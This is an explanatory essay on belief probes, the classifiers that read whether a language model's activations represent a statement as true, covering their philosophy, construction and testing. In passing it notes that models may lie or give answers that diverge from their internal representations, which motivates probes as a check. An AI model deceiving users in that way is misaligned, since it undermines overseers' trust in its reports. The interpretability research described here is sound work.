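# Do belief probes capture everything a neural network represents?

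## What a belief probe is and what it would mean for it to be complete

A belief probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal activity to detect whether the network represents a given statement as true. For each statement, the probe returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers build these probes mainly for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, whose written answers don't always reflect what happens inside them. If someone ran a very good belief probe on every statement anyone could think of, would the resulting numbers be a complete account of what the network represents?

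The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates the main reason to doubt that belief probes capture everything a network represents. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but the upper one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the lower one in reversed arrowheads, which makes the lower line look longer. A viewer who measures both lines learns that they are equal, but the lower one still looks longer. Suppose a belief probe worked on the viewer's brain. It would correctly return a number near 1 for "the two lines are equal in length" and a number near 0 for "the lower line is longer", but neither number would show how the lines look to the viewer.

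The viewer's judgement is what she believes about the lines after considering all her information. The appearance is how her visual system presents them, whether or not she believes they are that way. When she knows about an illusion like this one, her judgement is right but the appearance is still wrong. If we added "the lower line looks longer to me" to the list of statements, the probe might well return a number near 1. It would then be measuring a belief about an appearance, and much of the dispute is about whether that is as good as measuring the appearance itself.

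### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an initial list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes two steps at each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small conventional network updates each token's list. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

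An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per position. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses this model's activations at the last token of each prompt. It takes one from before the first layer and one from after each of the 34 layers, for a total of 89,600 numbers per prompt. Researchers usually choose the last token because attention lets each position use only itself and earlier positions, so no position before the last can draw on the whole statement.

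A linear probe turns one such list into a single probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here h is the activation, w is a list of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the products, adds b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose activations have only two entries, w = (2, −1), and b = −1. An activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. An activation of (0.2, 1.4) gives 0.4 − 1.4 − 1 = −2, so p is about 0.12. Researchers fit w and b to activations from statements whose labels they already know.

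Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations. If true and false statements separate along it, it is a truth direction. Moving an activation along w raises p, while moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged. Gemma's activations can therefore change in 2,559 independent directions without affecting p. A belief probe could miss a lot, but this does not by itself show that it misses anything of interest, since much of that variation may be irrelevant.

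Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of this form on networks that classify images. Their formula, softmax(Wh + b), handles any number of categories. With two, it reduces to the sigmoid above, where w is the difference between the two rows of W. They compared probes to thermometers because measuring does not alter the network. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe at the input misclassified 99 percent of validation images, while a probe after the last block of layers misclassified 31 percent. The layers cannot add information about an image that was not already in its pixels, but they change the form of that information. A linear probe measures whether the information lies where a single flat cut can separate the categories, so a high error rate does not show that the information is absent.

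A belief probe is defined by the property its makers want it to detect. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say an ideal one can tell whether the model believes a text is truthful, whether or not it is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly counts a false statement among a model's beliefs if the probe classifies it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses probes to check whether false facts that researchers had trained into a model resembled true ones in the model's internal representations. The probe receives only the model's activation, not the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein liken this to inferring from a brain scan whether somebody who is contemplating a claim believes it.

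### Propositional attitudes, active and idle

Most contemporary philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards something that can be true or false. People can take many different stances towards the same proposition. For example, they can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, suppose for the sake of argument that it will rain, or give rain a probability of one in four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts these stances into the belief-like (suspecting, expecting) and the desire-like (wishing, hoping). A common way to distinguish the two is by direction of fit, meaning that a belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it.

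The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI research needs this vocabulary, because a method that detects only the concept of war cannot distinguish a system that believes a war has occurred from one that has a war as its goal. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. Whether AI systems have minds is in dispute, so Chalmers uses the terms in a looser sense that doesn't depend on the answer, and belief probes need only this looser sense of "belief". A thermostat, for example, plausibly has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

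Attitudes can also be dispositional or occurrent. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and this belief is dispositional because it is inactive but available for use. If she wakes and actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgment is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations, which it computes afresh for each input, and its dispositional ones in its weights, the connection strengths fixed by training. This match is rough, because a fact that a user mentions early in a conversation can stay in the activations of those early tokens until a later question makes it relevant. That looks dispositional even though the weights have not changed.

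A probe takes activations as its input, so it can only read what is occurrent. To study a dispositional belief, a researcher has to feed in the statement, let the network process it, and probe the resulting activations. The judgement the network forms is presumably usually a fair sign of the dispositional belief, but in people the two can diverge. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers someone who sincerely affirms the intellectual equality of the races and yet often acts and reacts in ways that seem inconsistent with it. Even a perfect reading of that person's judgement would be misleading about their dispositional belief.

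### When an activation represents something

To claim that we have read everything a network represents, we need a test for when an activation represents something. Machine-learning papers often call every activation a "representation". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the word in a richer sense tied to explanation, in which we can say that a system would have failed at a task if it had not represented some property. Philosophers disagree about what this richer sense requires, but two conditions appear in many of their theories.

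The information condition requires an internal state to vary with what it supposedly represents. A good example is a network that learned the board game Othello from bare lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, recount how researchers trained probes on its activations to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. (These probes differ from a belief probe in one respect: each square needs its own, whereas a belief probe looks for the same property, taken to be true, across statements on any subject.)

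Harding gives the condition a measurable form. Write Z for the property, h for the activation, and H for uncertainty in bits. The information that the activations carry about the property is then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

or the uncertainty about Z before one knows h minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on fresh examples, in the usual measure (cross-entropy), cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains. A low loss therefore guarantees a minimum of information. If half the statements in a set are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits establishes that the activations carry at least 0.8. The guarantee runs only one way. An expected loss of 0.9 bits establishes at least 0.1, and a better probe might find the rest. This is awkward for anybody who wants to argue for completeness, since completeness is a claim that nothing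 remains unread, and a probe that comes back empty-handed cannot establish it.

A probe can also give correct answers about something the network does not represent. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine an Othello network that does not represent the board, but whose activations reveal the list of moves so far. A complex enough probe could recover the list, learn the rules during its own training, and work out the board from them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that keeping probes simple is one protection against this. A test of cause and effect is another.

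That test belongs to the use condition, which requires the rest of the system to use the state as a representation of the thing in question. Researchers check this by intervening, which means deliberately changing an activation and observing the effect on later processing and output. In the Othello network, they can change the activation pattern for a black tile on square e4 into the pattern for a white one. Chalmers reports that the network then makes moves that suit a white tile, so its play depends on the state the probe found.

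Harding also requires that the state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions similar to information and use but rejects this one, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a narrow task. The case of the two lines requires only that representations are sometimes wrong, which both positions allow.

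### Three claims of completeness

"Belief probes capture everything" could mean any of three things:

1. *Complete for beliefs*: belief probes read every belief that the network has.
2. *Complete for attitudes*: belief probes read every propositional attitude, including desires, intentions and suppositions.
3. *Complete for representations*: belief probes read every representation of any kind, whether or not it is an attitude.

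For a belief probe to count as complete, we can reasonably require it to give the right reading for any statement somebody puts to it, though somebody still has to think of the statement. We can't require it to list all of a system's beliefs, because the list would have no end. As Chalmers observes, a system that believes p arguably also has the dispositional belief p-or-q for every q.

To be complete for attitudes, a belief probe must capture a network's other attitudes, such as its goals, as well as its beliefs. If a probe on a chess program returns a low number for "I will win this game", we still don't know whether the program is trying to win. Probing the statement "my goal is to win" would settle this only if any system with a goal also believes that it has that goal. Chalmers's thermostat is a counterexample, since it has a goal but presumably no beliefs about its goals. Researchers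 also can't train a second probe for goals in the same way. They can label a statement like "Paris is in France" by looking up whether it is true, but they have no independent list of a network's goals.

In the thin usage of "representation", a belief probe can't capture everything a network represents, because a single probability can't preserve 2,560 numbers. In the explanatory usage, whether it can is a serious question, and appearances are the obvious candidates for what it would miss. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) looks for something similar in networks that remove noise from images. It distinguishes representations of how a picture is perceived from representations of what it depicts, and notes that earlier work on image-generating networks concentrated on what pictures depict.

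A probe that captured every representation would also capture every attitude and every belief, because beliefs are attitudes and attitudes are representations. The reverse does not hold. A belief probe could read beliefs correctly for every statement, including those about the two lines, and still miss the appearance that the lines are unequal. This would count against completeness for representations only if the appearance is itself a representation, with its own information and use, rather than a leftover from early processing that nothing else uses.

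How far the same case counts against completeness for attitudes depends on how broadly "attitude" is defined. Chalmers's "generalized" attitudes include a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings. He allows that perception arguably involves attitudes too, such as visually experiencing that an object is red and spherical, and that their contents may go beyond language. On this broad definition, an appearance is an attitude but not a belief, so a belief probe that misses it is incomplete for attitudes as well as for representations. On the traditional definition, which ties attitudes to sentence-like propositions, the case counts only against completeness for representations. Neither definition makes it a case against completeness for beliefs, because the viewer does believe that the lines are equal.

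## How belief probes are built

The most direct way to find a linear probe's direction w and number b is to fit them to labelled statements. Researchers can also find them without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Other probes return a board position or a list of facts about people instead of a single probability. Most of these methods date from 2021 to 2024, and researchers were still adapting them in 2025 and 2026.

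### Learning from labelled statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) recorded a language model's activations as it read or wrote a statement. They then trained a classifier to estimate, from those activations, the probability that the statement was truthful. The classifier is a supervised probe, meaning that researchers label every training example with the right answer.

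Statements are labelled by whether they are true, so if the network wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the label for that statement is the opposite of what a belief probe should learn. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) limited this problem by using only simple statements that Meta's open LLaMA-2 models very likely got right. They wrote each set of statements to a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y".

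Marks and Tegmark also tested where in the network to read activations. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked whether the statement was true. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run. If a copied activation made the model favour "TRUE" more, the activation at that layer and position affected the model's answer. Some of the influential activations were at the city's name, and some were at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The rest were at the statement's last word and its full stop, so they took their readings at the full stop.

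Their preferred way of finding the direction needs no fitting at all. Write μ⁺ for the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ for the average of the false ones. The difference-of-means direction and its probe are

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

They first subtract the overall average from every activation, which makes b unnecessary.

The usual alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the labels are as probable as possible. A small example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose activations have two entries. Being true adds (1, 0) and being false adds (−1, 0). Being about Europe adds (2, 2) and being about anywhere else adds (−2, −2). There are then four kinds of statement:

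| Statement | Activation | Difference of means, θ = (2, 0) | Logistic regression, w along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Europe | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, elsewhere | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, Europe | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, elsewhere | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference of means recovers the truth direction exactly, but it puts two of the four kinds of statement on the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression classifies all four kinds correctly, but moving an activation along its direction, (1, −1), makes the represented statement less about Europe as well as more true.

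Marks and Tegmark therefore keep θ as the truth direction and correct only the classification, using

$$p = \sigma(\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}h)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of h vary together within the true and false groups. The probe uses the correction for new statements from the training template but not for those from other templates, where the entries may vary together differently.

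The choice of direction matters most when researchers use the direction to change what the model does. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark used statements about cities to find one direction by difference of means and another by logistic regression. They then shifted the activations of false statements about Spanish words along each direction. The difference-of-means direction closed 77 percent of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, compared with 13 percent for logistic regression. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were much closer, at 58 and 55 percent.

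Any supervised probe may learn a property that merely correlates with truth in its training set. For example, true statements about cities, such as "Beijing is in China", tend to pair closely associated names, while true statements containing "not" tend to pair names that are less associated. Earlier probes had failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both kinds of statement together so that the correlation would tend to cancel out, and these probes generalised better. They used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

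Researchers still use supervised truth probes, for example in *Believe It or Not* (2025) and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Learning from contradictions

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, for cases in which people can't supply reliable labels. Researchers write each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", and record the activation for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Otherwise, a probe could satisfy the training objective just by detecting which word came last.

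The probe has the same form as before. Write p⁺ for its output on the "Yes" version and p⁻ for its output on the "No" version. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. Some possible outputs for a single question show why the method needs both:

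| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe trained with the consistency loss alone could output 0.5 for everything, and one trained with the confidence loss alone could output 0 for everything. To get a final answer, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first row and 0.15 in the last. These opposite answers have the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but can't determine which group is true. When Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, they used whichever assignment scored higher. They also describe how to use statements joined with "and" to identify the true group without labels, at least in principle.

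Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and adjusting for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7 percent on the same activations, so CCS missed a good deal of recoverable information. Its main attraction was that it stayed accurate under misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82 percent.

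However, a probe can achieve equally low losses by detecting any property that exactly one of the two answers has, even one unrelated to truth. For example, if each prompt also gives the opinion of somebody called Alice, exactly one answer agrees with her, so a probe that detects this agreement could reach a loss of zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption CCS needs, that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

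CCS has a recent descendant in Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, which covers 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They pair a "safe" claim, for example that women are effective leaders in many fields, with a "harmful" one, that women are too emotional to lead. They then add "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four probabilities per pair. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

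$$CI = p(\text{safe, Yes}) \cdot p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No}) \cdot p(\text{harmful, No})$$

If the probe returns 0.85 and 0.88 for the two "Yes" versions, and 0.15 and 0.12 for the "No" versions, the index is about 0.77, because the model seems to represent both claims as true. If the "Yes" versions instead get 0.92 and 0.14, the index is about 0.20. The index checks whether the readings are coherent, which a single CCS score cannot do. But researchers still have to write both claims, and a coherent pattern could come from the model's representation of which claim is acceptable to say.

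### Reading a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built the original Othello probes. Their network had eight layers, each producing 512 numbers for each move, and its 60 tokens were the squares on which a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Labels were easy to obtain because a program can replay a list of moves and record what is on every square. For each square, the probe takes the activation after the latest move and returns the probabilities that the square is black, white or empty.

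The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent. The 1.7 percent rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite came from probes with one extra layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, obtained a different result by labelling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were right on up to 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75.0 percent for black and white. Because the players alternate, a direction that separates "mine" from "yours" picks out black discs on odd turns and white discs on even ones, so it doesn't track colour across a whole game. The information was in a linear form, but the first researchers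 had trained their linear probes to predict colour rather than ownership.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network uses these directions. When they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves matched the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

Even an almost perfect board probe did not capture everything in this small network. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe that accurately detected which discs had just flipped, although "flipped" was not one of the three board labels. They also found that, late in the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that the network may then use simpler rules that don't require the whole board. If so, a complete and accurate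 reading of the board would still leave out part of what guides the network's play.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and that different models learned highly similar board features.

### Assembling propositions

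Researchers can train a probe for every square of an Othello board, but ordinary language has far too many propositions to train one for each. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) avoided this problem in small text worlds by giving the probe the proposition as well as the passage. In one world, a passage describes beakers of coloured liquid. The method uses the language model's encoder to encode a candidate proposition about the amount and colour of liquid in one beaker. It also averages the passage's activations over the words that first described that beaker. A classifier then uses both to choose the beaker's final state from a list of all possible states.

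*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a method that builds propositions from parts, such as a name and a job. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It has to match each name to the right job as well as detect the words, because the same names and jobs appear in "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse."

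The method has three steps:

1. *Detect the parts.* One probe looks for names, and others look for countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has a direction for every value on its list, which is the average activation for that value minus the average over all values. At each word, the probe returns the value whose direction fits best, or nothing if none fits well enough.
2. *Measure the binding.* The activation at "Greg" contains a component for the name and a second component that marks who or what it goes with. The activation at "nurse" has a matching component. A similarity score compares only these binding components, so it should be high for Greg and nurse and low for Greg and physicist.
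3. *Look up the match.* For every country, occupation and food, the method picks the name with the highest similarity score and puts out the pair as a proposition.

To find the binding components, Feng and colleagues start with a passage such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They erase the binding by moving the components for Alice and Bob to their midpoint, and do the same for Laos and Peru. The model's answers about where Alice lives are then no better than chance. They calculate which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, would restore the right answer. These pairs come from the second derivatives of the probability of a right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap which person went with which country.

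Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, a version of LLaMA-2 trained to follow instructions. They trained the probes on passages in a fixed template, then tested them on new templated passages, short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. Each passage contained six propositions about two people. The score was the number of propositions on both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either. A probe that lists five of the six correct propositions and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71. The average score was 0.99 on templated passages, 0.90 on stories and 0.78 on Spanish translations. The probe's list was exactly right for 97, 55 and 26 percent of passages, respectively.

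The probes were most useful when something pushed the model toward wrong answers. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the templated passages, the probes produced a fully correct list 98 percent of the time, compared with only 7 percent for questioning the model. When a passage gave people jobs that were unusual for their gender, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased, which suggests that stereotypes can affect the binding itself.

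The method depends on a small, closed world of four lists and three relations. Each list belongs to a single relation, so the method labels any occupation bound to a name as WorksAs, regardless of the verb. The similarity score became unreliable when a passage included three people.

More recent work has had trouble probing for facts that change during a passage. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses passages about seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and trains 100 yes-no probes, one for each object. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes on the final token could not consistently recover the state of all the boxes. Probes commonly read only this token, so they may miss facts that the model keeps at earlier positions or works out only when they become relevant. High accuracy can also mislead. If all seven boxes are full, probes that always answer "not present"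 are correct for 18 of the 21 objects when tested on any one box.

### What the outputs have room for

Board and propositional probes, like truth probes, can test only for things that somebody chose beforehand. A board probe needs its three labels, and a propositional probe needs its lists of names and attributes. Most belief probes also need training examples with known answers. CCS trains without them, but its users still need a way to tell which of its two groups is the true one.

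The probes' outputs also don't indicate the kind of attitude involved. For example, if "nurse" binds to "Greg" in "Greg hopes to become a nurse. Laura is a physicist," the lookup step returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse), just as it would if Greg were already a nurse. Researchers could add a relation called HopesToWorkAs, but it would describe Greg's hopes, not the network's. Chalmers observes that research of this kind has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

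Probes can also confuse appearances with judgements, because most training data doesn't separate the two. In ordinary pictures, the line that looks longer usually is longer. If a network represented both how long lines look and how long it judges them to be, a supervised probe trained on ordinary pictures could learn either direction, or a mixture, and score equally well. CCS is more exposed to this problem because it uses no labels. "The lower line looks longer" is either true or false, so an appearance can satisfy the consistency and confidence losses as well as a judgement can, and CCS would find whichever was more prominent. To measure the two separately, researchers would need two probes and a set of known illusions for which the correct appearance and judgement labels differ.

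## How probes are tested, and how belief probes have fared

A belief probe can score well on new statements without detecting belief. It may have memorised its training examples, learned a property that usually accompanies truth, or found a pattern that the network computes but never uses. Researchers have to test the probe itself rather than ask the model what it believes, because models hallucinate and may lie, as *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out.

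### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe again on meaningless labels. They were studying grammar, but the method also works for truth. For example, a researcher with several statements about each of 20,000 towns could toss a coin for each town and label all of its statements "red" or "blue". The network can't represent these colours because its training ended before the coin tosses. If a probe trained on some of the statements can predict the colours of the rest, it must have memorised each town's colour.

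A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Here are some invented results for two probes:

| Probe | Accuracy on true or false | Accuracy on red or blue | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 62% | 30 points |
| Several layers | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate about truth, but it is almost as accurate on the coin tosses, so its 95 percent could come largely from memorization. The linear probe's 92 percent is better evidence that the activations already separate true statements from false ones. Low selectivity makes a probe's accuracy poor evidence that the activations contain the information, though the information may still be there. High selectivity doesn't show which property the probe has found. "True" and "commonly believed" are both meaningful properties, and a probe for either would do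 far better on its own labels than on coin tosses.

### Transfer and intervention

To find out which property a probe has learned, researchers test it on statements for which the candidate properties imply different answers. For example, a probe that has learned whether two names are closely associated, rather than whether a statement is true, should fail on sentences containing "not". These transfer tests rule out only the alternatives that researchers have thought of and built test sets for.

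An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. Herrmann and Levinstein describe what a convincing result would look like. A prompt tells a model that it is raining, that "you" don't want to get wet, and that you could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the direction seems to guide its reasoning. This would be better evidence than getting the model to answer "FALSE" to a direct question, because pushing along some direction could do that just by making the word "FALSE" more likely.

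Intervention and transfer to new tasks can each catch problems with a probe that the other test misses. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations along six probe directions changed a model's behaviour in the predicted ways. The paper notes that the directions could still have been shortcuts that worked only on the kinds of task used in training. To check this, the researchers applied probes trained on mathematical and knowledge-heavy tasks to a set of factual questions, without retraining, and the probes still worked.

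A probe can also rely on different parts of a network from those that produce the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced both sets of parts. Removing parts that only the probe relied on made the probe's score collapse but almost never changed the output. Removing parts that only the output relied on usually flipped the output but barely changed the probe's score. A probe can therefore be accurate because of processing that makes little difference to what the model writes.

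These tests bear on Harding's conditions for representation. Accuracy on fresh examples, with a control task to guard against memorisation, bears on the information condition, and interventions bear on the use condition. The remaining condition is that the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. For grammar, a single experiment can bear on both use and misrepresentation. After the word "People", a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the activation from plural to singular and the model switches to "is", the model has used the edited activation as a representation of number, and that representation is wrong because "People" is plural.

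Belief is harder to test in this way because the expected effect depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help an honest speaker and a deceiver equally, but the two say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein also regard the capacity to misrepresent as a redundant requirement for belief, since anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value.

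### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to varying degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the facts. Beliefs can be false, but we attribute them to language models partly to explain the models' success, and false beliefs wouldn't explain it. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can find out later where the speaker is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is much harder to check whether a belief is reasonable than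 whether it is true.

This standard can't be applied to statements like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where we would most like to know a model's beliefs. It can be applied only to settled facts, and for these, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. A probe that returns 0.9 for "the cup is to the right of the dog" should return about 0.9 for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and about 0.1 for "the cup is not to the right of the dog". Its readings should also be consistent for statements joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. However, properties other than belief can be just as coherent,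 which is the weakness of contrast-consistent search.

Uniformity requires the same probing method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on medicine or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein justify this requirement on practical grounds. If a model represented truth differently for every subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them without labels for each new subject. Uniformity does not require one direction at one layer. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences worked better at later layers, and a rule that specified the layer in advance for each kind of sentence would count as uniform.

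Use corresponds closely to Harding's condition of the same name, and the umbrella example is a test of it.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to linear probes, testing them on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on individual attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take them to support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes on some philosophical accounts. One of these is minimal functionalism, roughly the view that a state is a belief if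 it plays a belief's basic causal role.

Moderate coherence is a problem for completeness, but either the probe or the model could be responsible. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for one wording of a claim and 0.4 for another. The probe may be wrong about one of them, or it may be right about both because the model treats the two wordings differently. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. We can detect the inconsistency with the four standards, but we can't use them to determine its source.

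### Sentences containing "not"

The best-known failure of a belief probe came from a simple transfer test. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated statements. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

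Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the result depends heavily on which layer researchers probe. They trained a linear probe at every layer of four models and focused mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained their simplest probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

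The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements without "not". On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but they classified these statements well in the middle layers, even though their training data contained no negated statements.

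An AUROC of 0 is much further from guessing than the early accuracy figures were, and it needs a different explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed in 2024 that two directions are involved. One separates true from false whether or not a sentence contains "not". The other reverses when "not" appears:

| Statement | Truth | Direction that reverses | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
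| Paris is in France | True | High | High |
| Paris is in Australia | False | Low | Low |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | Low | High |
| Paris is not in France | False | High | Low |

A probe trained only on the first two statements could learn either direction. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction accounted for. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent and the general one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, both accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. The early layers may represent little more than whether the two names belong together, and the network may take "not" into account later.

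For simple facts, then, probes failed partly because they read from layers that were too early. They had more trouble with claims that take some working out. Poulis and colleagues also tested sums, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", and counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." For these, probes could read truth only from much later layers, and the directions were less stable from layer to layer. The more steps a claim required, the less well probes transferred. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could improve transfer to simple facts.

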